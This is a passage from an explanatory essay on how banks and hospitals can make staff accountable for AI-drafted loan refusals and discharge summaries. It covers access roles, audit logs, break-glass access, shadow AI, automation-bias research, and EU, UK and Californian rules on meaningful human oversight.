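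The administrator handles no cases but could do the most damage, for instance by granting an approver role to an accomplice. Sandhu and colleagues recommend keeping administrative permissions separate from ordinary ones. If the bank also bars anyone from holding both kinds of role, its administrators can manage access but cannot use the powers they grant. The same article cites a NIST study of 28 organisations, which found it desirable to let administrators add people to existing roles without being able to create roles or change what they permit. A second, smaller group would then define the roles, and the log would have to record every role granted as well as every loan.

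The bank can also require staff to hold one role before they receive another. It might create a role for staff who have completed training on the AI tool, and let administrators assign the underwriter role only to people who already have the training role. This prevents an untrained person from getting access by accident, but it does not show that the training was effective.

### One refusal in the log

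The woman has applied for £9,000, which is above the underwriter's limit, so her application needs both approvals. An audit log is a protected record of who did what in a system, and when. The log for her application might look like this:

| Time | Person and role | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Employee 2114, analyst | Input: her application form and the credit file as it stood at 10:02. Runs scoring model 4.2 and letter model 1.9. |
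| 10:03 | None (automatic) | Output: a score of 41 out of 100 and a recommendation to refuse, mainly because of an unpaid debt of £3,100. The draft letter gives her short time at her current address as the reason. |
| 10:09 | Employee 2114, analyst | Edit: replaces the reason with the unpaid debt. The log keeps both wordings. |
| 10:31 | Employee 0827, underwriter | Approval: agrees to the refusal. The software sends the case on because the loan exceeds £7,500. |
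| 11:15 | Employee 0306, second approver | Approval: confirms the refusal. The bank sends the letter. |

Everyone in this case held the right role, and the analyst caught a false reason in the draft. The refusal was still wrong because the debt belonged to someone else with the same name.

When the woman complains, the bank can use the log to trace the mistake. The stored input includes the debt, so the error came from the credit file and not from the scoring model. The bank has to keep the file as it was that morning, because the credit reference agency may have corrected it since. The original draft of the letter shows a separate fault, which is that the letter model invented a reason. If the log held only the final letter, the validator would never learn of this fault, and the next analyst might not notice an invented reason.

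The bank needs to record the model version because a provider may change its product. If false reasons begin to appear in the week that letter model 1.9 replaces 1.8, the validator can find every letter the new version drafted. The bank also needs to store each draft along with its input, because a language model can write different text from the same input and the bank may be unable to reproduce the original.

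An audit log is of little use if the people whose actions it records can change it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguish between adding an entry to a patient's treatment record and modifying existing entries, and the log needs the same distinction. The lending software should be able to add entries, but no role in the table should be able to delete or rewrite them. Otherwise an administrator could grant an improper permission, let someone use it and then erase the evidence.

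The entries for 10:31 and 11:15 prove that two people approved the refusal, but not that either of them compared the debt with the woman's date of birth or previous address. The software can disable the approve button until an underwriter opens the credit file, but it cannot make the underwriter read it. Sandhu and colleagues deliberately left duties, meaning obligations to perform tasks, out of their models and thought that duties needed further research. The bank's roles therefore determine who could check the letter, but they may not make anyone accountable for checking it.

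### When a hospital has to break the rules

A hospital can use much of the same design. A clinical safety team can read logs without signing anything, and an administrator can grant access without opening patients' records. But the ward doctor both edits and signs the draft discharge summary, so a strict four-eyes check would require a second doctor for every discharge. Many hospitals would probably limit the check to the riskiest part, the list of medicines, and have a pharmacist confirm it.

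The larger difference between banking and medicine is how much harm a delay can do when access control blocks the wrong person. If the bank's second approver is ill and nobody else holds the role, the woman waits until the next day, but a patient may not be able to wait ten minutes.

The man with pneumonia might come back by ambulance at two in the morning, bleeding heavily. The emergency doctor would need to know which medicines he takes and why the ward stopped one of them. Her role covers patients in her own department, but his notes from last week belong to another ward. Strictly applied, the rules would require her to phone an administrator.

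Break-glass access is emergency access beyond a person's normal role, which the system logs and someone reviews afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. In a hospital, a doctor chooses the emergency option, enters a reason, and can then read a patient's notes for a few hours. The system flags the session in its log, and the next day a privacy officer asks whether the patient was in fact hers. In the formal model, the hospital has given her an extra role for a short time and decides afterwards whether she should have had it.

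Emergency "break-glass" access gives up some prevention in return for speed. A nurse can use it to read a neighbour's record, and only the likelihood of a review deters the nurse, so a hospital that never reviews its break-glass entries has in effect opened its records to everyone with an account. If emergency doctors use this access on every shift, their normal role is too narrow, and the few improper uses will be hard to find among hundreds of proper ones.

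The emergency role should also follow least privilege. The doctor needs to read the notes, and perhaps to have the AI system summarise them. She has no urgent need to sign another ward's discharge summaries or change the system's settings, so break-glass access should not allow either.

Emergency access would not have helped the locum, who had no account, because the audit log can record an emergency user only if the system can identify that user. The hospital needs a way to issue personal accounts within minutes to doctors who start at short notice, or staff will go on lending their own.

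### Rules that already require these controls

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 requires American hospitals to have several of these controls. Its Privacy Rule limits most uses and disclosures of patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A hospital must identify which people or classes of people in its workforce need access, and to what kinds of information. This is close to listing the roles and permissions in the formal model. The minimum-necessary limit does not apply when a hospital sends information to another health care provider for treatment, so the family doctor can receive the whole discharge summary.

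The Security Rule, which covers electronic patient information, requires a unique name or number for each user. Staff who share a login defeat the purpose of this identifier. The rule also requires hospitals to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in their systems, and a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency. Break-glass access is one way to meet the emergency requirement, which also covers events such as power cuts.

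These provisions predate AI drafting tools but apply to them because a draft about an identifiable patient is patient information. They do not list what a log must contain, so each hospital decides whether to record the details most useful for tracing an AI error, such as which model produced the draft and what the text was before the doctor edited it. A hospital might therefore satisfy the audit requirement by recording only who opened the man's notes and who signed his summary.

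Both rules were under revision in 2026. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November. They take effect on 19 January 2027, and hospitals have until 19 July 2027 to comply, according to *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026). The changes expressly allow hospitals to share information with social services and community organisations to coordinate a patient's care, but the minimum necessary standard still applies. If an AI system drafts a referral to a meal delivery service for the man with pneumonia, the service may need his address and diet but will not need his history of bleeding.

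The Security Rule has not changed yet. HHS proposed a major revision in January 2025, but it has moved the expected date for final amendments from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The new date is still a projection. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains that the proposal would, among other changes, end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures. Hospitals can currently replace an addressable measure with an alternative if they document why the original is not reasonable. The delay therefore affects automatic log-off, an addressable measure that makes it harder for one doctor to work in a session another has left open. It does not weaken the requirements for unique identifiers, emergency access and audit controls, which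 are already compulsory.

Banks have comparable obligations. Under American regulators' information security guidelines, banks must consider access controls, dual control and segregation of duties for staff who handle customer information, and adopt the measures they find appropriate. The European Union is more prescriptive. Technical standards under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, require firms to apply least privilege and segregation of duties, and to limit shared accounts so that they can identify who did what in their systems.

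### Restrictions set by the developer

In all these cases, the deployer decides what each member of its staff may do. The company that develops a model can also restrict access before any bank or hospital assigns roles.

Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for access.

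The bank divides its lending roles so that no employee acting alone can commit fraud or send out an unchecked refusal, while Anthropic's restriction is aimed at people who might use a capable model to attack computer systems or cause biological harm. The developer also knows less about its applicants than the bank knows about its employees. It can ask a hospital what research it does, but it cannot easily tell which of the hospital's four thousand employees belong to the research team or when one of them leaves.

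If Anthropic accepts a teaching hospital's application for Mythos, the hospital still has to create a role for the researchers, log what they do and keep the model off the wards. If Anthropic refuses, the hospital cannot grant access by creating a role, because it cannot give a role a permission it does not have itself. A person can use the model only if both the developer and the deployer allow it. Sandhu and colleagues describe the same arrangement for computer systems that combine several kinds of access control, where a request succeeds only if every kind permits it.

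The two kinds of restriction are easy to confuse when a deployer describes its safeguards. A hospital may truthfully tell patients that only approved organisations can use its research model, even though everyone in its research department logs in with the same password. The developer's approval would be valid, but the hospital could not tell from its log who had asked the model about a particular patient.

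## Whether restricting access makes people accountable

A bank or hospital that has to say who is accountable for its AI can easily produce a list of authorised users. Few organisations write out the reasoning that leads from such a list to accountability, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Only people with the right role can use the system, so the organisation knows who used it.
2. The organisation gives that role only to competent people.
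3. Competent people whom the organisation can identify are able to explain their decisions.
4. People who expect to explain their decisions take more care over them.

If all this is true, restricted access makes staff answerable for what they do with AI, and better at it too.

The argument has a gap regardless of the evidence, because an access role gives nobody the right to demand an explanation and sets no consequences for a bad one. A bank can keep flawless logs that its head of lending never reads. At best, access control makes it possible to hold people accountable, and only if the four claims are true of real banks and hospitals.

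### AI use that no log records

An audit log identifies an account, and the organisation assumes that the account's owner was using it. In hospitals that assumption is often wrong, because staff use each other's logins. Hassidim and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), surveyed 299 residents, interns, medical students and nurses, and 73.6% said they had obtained a colleague's password. The online survey was voluntary, so the true share could be a good deal lower, but borrowing a login is probably still common.

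When someone borrows another person's login, the system still records their activity, but under the wrong name. The employer may have no record at all if staff use unapproved AI tools, a practice known as shadow AI.

Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, discovered an "internal incident" on 5 May 2026, according to a filing by its parent company, CB Financial Services (2026), to the American securities regulator. Tearsheet's *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI* reports that an employee had uploaded a file of customer data to an AI tool. The data included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the filing as the first report of a material cybersecurity incident that arose from unauthorised use of AI and involved no outside attack. The incident did not disrupt the bank's operations, but the company judged it material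 because of the volume and sensitivity of the data.

Restricting access by role would not have prevented this if the employee's job included opening that file. A role can let someone read a customer's details inside the bank's system, but it cannot stop them from copying those details into a website. Wilson Sonsini recommends software that detects and blocks sensitive data being sent to an unauthorised AI tool. This works on the bank's own network, but it cannot stop an employee from photographing the screen with a personal phone.

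Several companies have tried to measure how common shadow AI is. In December 2025 Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 American health professionals, half of them administrators. Of those surveyed, 40% had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, nearly 20% had used one, and one in ten had done so for direct patient care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* describes a smaller survey, in which 58% of 136 front-line staff had used a generic AI tool such as ChatGPT for work in the past month.

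The figures for finance are at least as high. LexisNexis' *The Future of AI in Financial Services* (2026) reports that nearly half of professionals use unauthorised tools. Mitchell's *Financial firms face shadow AI risk, Nutanix finds* (2026) describes a Nutanix survey in which 66% of IT executives in the sector had encountered AI applications or agents introduced by employees outside IT. HRreview's *UK financial services employees call for AI transparency and safeguards* reports a British survey by Smarsh, which found that 37% of finance staff often use public AI tools at work.

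All these figures need some discounting, because Wolters Kluwer, LexisNexis, Nutanix and Smarsh sell products that a worried bank or hospital might buy. The figures also measure different things. Smarsh, for example, counts Microsoft Copilot as a public tool, though a bank may well have approved it. But even the lowest figure is 20%, the share of hospital staff who admitted to using an unauthorised tool, so a list of authorised users cannot show who is using AI.

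Shadow use also leaves the record of each case incomplete. If the ward doctor pastes the pneumonia patient's notes into ChatGPT on a phone and copies the draft back, the hospital's log will show only that the doctor entered a discharge summary. The hospital will know who signed the summary but not that a model wrote the list of medicines, so if staff discover the blood thinner error, they will not think to check other summaries for the same fault.

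### Holding the role and knowing the model

Holding the underwriter role shows that a bank appointed someone to approve loans, not that the person knows anything about the model that drafts the letters. Twenty years of lending teach an underwriter how borrowers get into trouble, but not that a language model will sometimes give a plausible reason that played no part in the score. What the underwriter does learn about the model can also go out of date, because a new version may fail in different cases from the old one.

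Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for human oversight that treats permission as only one part of what they call oversight capability. An overseer also needs the expertise and willingness to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the job. An administrator can grant permission quickly, but the other requirements take longer to meet, and the access system cannot check for them.

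Banks still seem fairly confident of their staff's ability. American Banker's *Banks and credit unions say they're growing more fluent in AI* (2026) reports a March survey of 206 banking professionals, 64% of whom called their organisation at least moderately fluent in AI. Yet 27% said their organisation had no measure of AI literacy, and only 14% said it used training or certification as a measure. Staff mostly learn from colleagues and on the job (63%), while 35% reported formal internal training. In the Smarsh survey of British finance staff, 55% had never had formal training in AI tools.

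*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that predates current AI systems but gives some idea of what training can add. Skitka had 144 students carry out simulated flight tasks, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that was usually right. Six times the aid failed to announce an event that needed a response, and six times it gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate.

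Skitka told some students only that they could check the aid against the instruments, and they followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Students told that they must check followed an average of 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Skitka also ordered the remaining students to check, but taught them about the mistakes people make with automated aids and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid had missed them.

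If the result carries over to hospitals, training about the drafting tool's faults should help a ward doctor notice a blood thinner the draft wrongly lists. It may help less with an allergy the draft leaves out, because nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to look for it. The students began the task soon after their training, so the benefit might fade over a few months of ordinary work.

A certificate's value depends on the test the user passed to get it. Completing a general course in AI literacy is weak evidence that an underwriter can catch an invented reason in a refusal letter. The bank would learn more if it gave underwriters twenty old cases containing errors that the current model makes and counted how many of the errors they found. It could then suspend the role after a major update until they had passed again. This would be a nuisance if the provider updated its model every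 month, so the bank might require a new test only when its validator finds that the pattern of errors has changed.

### Reasons that explain nothing

A competent person whose name is in the log may still be unable to explain a decision, especially months later. One remedy is to make staff record a reason when they make the decision, as hospitals do when they ask a doctor why she needs break-glass access.

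Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital record system that made extensive use of exceptions to its normal access rules. Staff used these exceptions so often and so widely that they were not really exceptional. Many of the recorded reasons were predefined or uninformative, and the log was so large that Røstad and Edsberg thought it infeasible to audit for misuse. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which uses a simulation to compare role-based control with an alternative, similarly concludes that a large hospital could not review all its exceptional accesses, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very large job.

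In an invented but plausible example, hospital staff open 2,000 records a day by exception, and a privacy officer needs five minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 officers. One officer could check a random 3% in five hours, so a nurse who looked up a neighbour's record once would have a 97% chance of avoiding review. If the nurse did it ten times, the officer would still have only a 26% chance of picking at least one of those entries, and might accept an entry that gives the reason as "patient care". A hospital does better to search for suspicious patterns, such as employees opening the records of patients who live on their street.

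Røstad and Edsberg found the informative reasons in the log useful for working out how the hospital could meet staff's needs without exceptional access, for instance by widening a role that was too narrow. The log was therefore more promising for redesigning permissions than for catching wrongdoers.

A bank that makes underwriters state why they agree with each AI recommendation could easily repeat the hospital's experience, with busy underwriters picking "consistent with file" from a menu.

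### Whether expecting questions makes people careful

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people rely less blindly on automation when they must answer for the result. They made some participants in a simulated flight task accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants showed less automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

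Both forms of accountability concerned getting things right. A loan officer whose manager asks only about the length of the queue also expects to be questioned, but may respond by working faster rather than more carefully.

The result was weaker for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to highly automated cockpits and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a post hoc analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Perhaps professional pilots already feel about as accountable as an experimenter could make them. If so, licensed doctors may be more like pilots than students in this respect.

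In Liu and Wu's study, telling physicians that they were fully responsible barely changed their accuracy, but reminders shown when they disagreed with the AI were associated with better results. In Skitka's NASA experiment, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the automated aid had no effect. A reminder may work only if it appears rarely and when there is something to resolve.

Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, finds surprisingly little research on how the two interact. In the experiments above, researchers varied what people were accountable for, or how responsible they were told to feel. They did not test whether having a personal login makes people expect to be questioned, which the argument for restricting access assumes. Experienced staff at a hospital with a log too large to audit have good reason not to expect questions.

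### When two people share the check

A bank that doubts one reviewer may add another. Gaube and colleagues found a weakness in adding reviewers when they tried out a template for describing how an organisation oversees an AI system. The template covers who does the task, who oversees it, what information the overseers receive, and when and how they should intervene. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics.

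The hiring case had two formally designated overseers. After the researchers wrote down the overseers' roles and the thresholds for decisions, they saw a risk that each overseer would leave the task to the other, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The exercise was on paper, so it could not show how often people do this.

In Skitka's simulated flights, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, even though both members of each pair knew they were responsible for monitoring. The student in the co-pilot's seat also had multiplication problems to do, much as a second approver has other work. The experiment showed no sign of a large benefit from adding a second person, but it could have missed a modest one because its 48 pairs and 48 single students were spread over twelve combinations of training, prompts and crew size.

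At the bank, an underwriter working alone might catch 70 of every 100 wrong refusals. An equally good second approver who checked independently would raise the total to 91. But if each checked less carefully because the other was there, and caught only 45, together they would catch about 70. The bank would be paying two people to catch as many errors as one could, although its log would show two approvals on every case.

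Responsibility can become diffuse at senior levels too. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of the 118 firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey had an accountable person for their AI framework. Most firms, however, named at least three accountable people or bodies. That can work if each is accountable for something different. Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to involve several people, and argue that the organisation must give each a clear task. For example, the underwriter could confirm that every debt in the file belongs to the applicant, while the second approver compares the reason in the letter with the reason behind the score. If a false debt gets through, both know whose check failed.

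### What restriction costs

Access control also keeps out people who would have used the tool well. Rader and Brownstein (2026) observe in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that physicians are adopting generative AI faster than health systems can evaluate it. They note that language models optimised for diagnostic reasoning have already outperformed clinicians on complex real-world case reports, so patients may miss some benefit while a committee deliberates.

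In Skitka's first NASA experiment, 80 students worked with or without the automated aid. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Yet they responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68. A bank that withholds a good model from most of its underwriters prevents some errors caused by relying on it, but probably accepts a larger number of ordinary errors, which affect its customers.

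European hospitals cannot always solve the problem by approving tools faster. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* that AI tools for clinical purposes must undergo a conformity assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT have not had one. A Swedish doctor who consults ChatGPT about a diagnosis is therefore using an unauthorised tool, even if the hospital has no objection.

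Staff tend to bypass the approved route when they find it too slow. Half of the respondents to Wolters Kluwer's survey cited faster workflows as a reason for using unauthorised tools, and 45% of the finance professionals in LexisNexis's survey cited efficiency. Tearsheet reports that experts think stricter policies address the wrong problem, because banks buy AI tools before mapping the work the tools should support.

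Evidence on outright bans is thin. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a survey of 1,005 British family doctors, a quarter of whom used generative AI in their clinical work. Of those users, 71% said it reduced their workload, and 71% used ChatGPT. Doctors whose employers had banned these tools reported higher use than others, as did those who had received training. Only 35 doctors were under a ban, and some employers may have imposed one because their doctors were already using AI. Still, the survey gives managers little reason to expect that a ban will end the practice.

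Many employees say they would welcome a record of what they do. In the first Smarsh survey, nearly 70% of the British finance staff said they would feel more confident if their employer monitored and captured AI outputs, and FF News reports a figure of 81% in a later survey. Smarsh sells that kind of monitoring, but the answers make sense because a record helps employees who have followed the rules prove it.

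For drafting and summarising, a bank or hospital would probably do better to let many employees use an approved tool under their own names than to restrict it to a few and push everyone else towards unapproved tools on their phones. It can still allow only a few people to sign or send the results. The tool has to be good enough, because giving more people a model that leaves allergies out of summaries would spread the error faster.

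### What an approval in the log proves

When the ombudsman asks about the refused car loan, the bank can use its log to show that employee 0306 confirmed the refusal and had the authority to do so as second approver. Both points are hard to dispute unless someone else was using the account.

The refusal was wrong, but that does not settle whether employee 0306 judged the case well. If the stranger's debt appeared under the woman's own address and date of birth, even a careful approver would have confirmed the refusal. If it appeared under an address where she had never lived, a careful approver should have stopped. To find out which happened, an experienced lender has to read the file as it stood that morning, preferably before learning the outcome, and decide what a competent approver would have done.

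## What the law counts as real human oversight

It is fair to hold employee 0306, who confirmed the refusal of the car loan, to the standard of a competent approver only if they had a real chance to meet it. Human oversight is real when the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result from the machine. If any of these is missing, the approval records who signed off on the decision but does not serve as a check on it.

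No law sets out all four conditions. European, British and Californian rules each cover some of them, and most contain little about time.

### Information, competence, time and authority

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes meaningful oversight, in which a person actively improves decisions rather than just completing a formality, from effective oversight, which has a tangible good effect, such as preventing harm. An underwriter who studies every file but never notices a false debt provides meaningful but not effective oversight. The law mostly regulates the conditions for oversight, because a regulator can check those before anyone is harmed.

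The EDPS adopts four conditions for real human oversight from the researcher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues, though it offers no legal interpretation in this paper. The system must give the reviewer a means of intervening, and the reviewer must have the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reduce the risks to everyone affected. The EDPS also calls for expertise and enough time.

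The second approver at the bank needs to see the credit file and the factors behind the score. An approver who sees only "41 out of 100" and a draft letter has no basis for disagreeing with the score. Competence includes knowing both lending and the model's usual mistakes.

The time a reviewer needs depends on what they are asked to decide. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Similarly, a ward doctor can check in seconds that a discharge summary names the right patient, but has to read six days of notes to know whether each medicine should continue.

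People can be unable to use their authority in practice even when the rules grant it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to disagree.

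An overseer's intentions are harder to legislate for. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system. The participants were no more inclined to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer could therefore have the information, competence, time and authority to overturn an unfair refusal and still approve it because it suits the bank.

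### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring and many medical devices.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. For the loan model, the provider might show the officer which debt lowered the score and warn the bank that the model cannot detect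 a mixed-up credit file.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires that these people have enough time. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes time, since an officer with a minute for each case can make little use of training or an override button. But a provider can comply fully with Article 14 without having any say in how many cases the bank gives each officer.

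Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and lets banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for both running examples, because a borrower may discover a false debt only when she next applies for credit, and a patient may not connect a bleed with an old discharge summary.

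Article 14(5) contains the Act's only requirement for two reviewers. A deployer may not act on an identification by certain biometric systems, such as one that matches a face in a crowd against a database, until two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to police and border work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Logs for these biometric systems must also identify the people who verified the result.

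No equivalent rule exists for credit or medicine. Under the AI Act, a single officer may refuse a loan and a single doctor may accept a proposed diagnosis, and the system's log need not name either of them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. But the checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a formal test of compliance.

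### When the AI Act's duties begin

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 binds banks or hospitals. The duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these uses include credit assessment. The annex exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank may have to meet Article 14 for its loan scores but not for its fraud alerts.

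AI in products that EU safety law already regulates has until 2 August 2028 to comply. This includes medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Negotiators disagreed until late in the talks about how to treat these devices. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws into a part of the Act where most of its provisions do not apply directly, but the final text moved only the machinery law. Medical devices therefore remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law.

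The overlap may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device makers can follow existing product law instead of particular AI Act duties, provided that law protects people at least as well. The Commission may limit the duties in Article 14, but not those in Article 26. A manufacturer might eventually design for oversight under device law alone, but the hospital would still have to find a competent person with the authority to disagree. Software that only drafts discharge summaries may not be a medical device, in which case it probably falls outside both groups.

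If a provider puts a scoring model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Copies sold after that date are also exempt if the design is the same. Banks retrain scoring models regularly, so they will probably argue with regulators over when retraining counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

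### When a credit score is the decision

Until then, the main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* explains that European data protection authorities read this right as a general ban on such decisions. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

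Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one click by an employee were enough to avoid it, any lender could get around the rule. Hogan Lovells interprets "solely" as meaning without meaningful and active human participation. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) recommends looking at the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Diligence adds to the four conditions because it concerns what the reviewer actually did with the chance to disagree.

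When a lender refuses a loan, another company has often calculated the applicant's score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score. The agency described its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret. It added that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

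In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. It ruled that an agency makes an automated decision by calculating a score if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection if the score counted only as a preparatory step. The applicant would then get an explanation from neither the agency, which could say that it had decided nothing, nor the bank, which could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

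Article 22 therefore still applies to the agency when a human at the bank makes the decision but nearly always follows the score. The court gave no percentage for "strongly", and a percentage alone would be misleading. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a lender's usual cut-off. If staff refuse 990 of them without opening a file, the score has in effect decided those cases. If they read every file and still refuse 990, the score may have been right. The EDPS paper raises the same problem with a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases.

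Hiding the score is one way to tell these lenders apart. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing how staff decide without the system's support. If officers who see only the files approve 300 of the same 1,000 applicants, the score must be changing many of their decisions. The officers may be wrong about the 300, but the bank could no longer say that the score merely confirmed what they would have decided.

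If a bank calculates its own score, it is responsible for both the scoring and the lending, so which step counts as the decision matters less than whether its officer plays a meaningful part. Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When is a decision automated* that legal definitions fail to capture the many systems that assist human decision-makers without replacing them. Her evidence comes from migration and asylum, but the criticism also fits a lender whose officers give a score moderate weight. The SCHUFA ruling brings some assisted decisions within Article 22, and leaves out those where the score is influential but not dominant.

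An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's finances as too weak. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step would be enough. The agency could instead explain how different data would have changed the result. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

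This kind of explanation could have exposed the error in the car loan. If the woman had been told "without the unpaid debt of £3,100, your score would have been 63 instead of 41", she would have seen that her score counted a debt she had never owed. She knows more about her own debts than any reviewer at the bank. However, she applied in Britain, where courts may consider these two rulings but do not have to follow them.

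### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's finances or reliability. It is therefore harder to show meaningful human involvement in a loan decision that relies almost entirely on a score. The Act does not specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

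The larger change is in what a company may do once it accepts that a decision is automated. An EU bank may make such a decision only under one of the exceptions. A British bank may generally refuse car loans automatically if it tells applicants about such decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But a significant automated decision that uses health data generally requires the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

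A British lender that employs officers to approve refusals can argue that their involvement is meaningful and that these safeguards therefore do not apply. This could leave the woman worse off than an openly automated refusal would. If the bank admits that a machine refused her, she has a right to ask a person to review the decision, and she can explain that the debt is not hers. But she has to rely on the ordinary complaints process if an officer glanced at the refusal for a minute beforehand and the bank calls this meaningful involvement. Where she does get a review, the reviewer also needs the time and authority to change the result.

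### Decisions reserved for a licensed professional

A legislature can also name the profession that must make a decision. California did this in Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which has applied since January 2025. It covers health insurers that use AI in utilisation review, in which an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary and so whether to pay for it.

The insurer may use AI to help, but the AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. This person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also bars the AI from relying solely on data about groups of patients.

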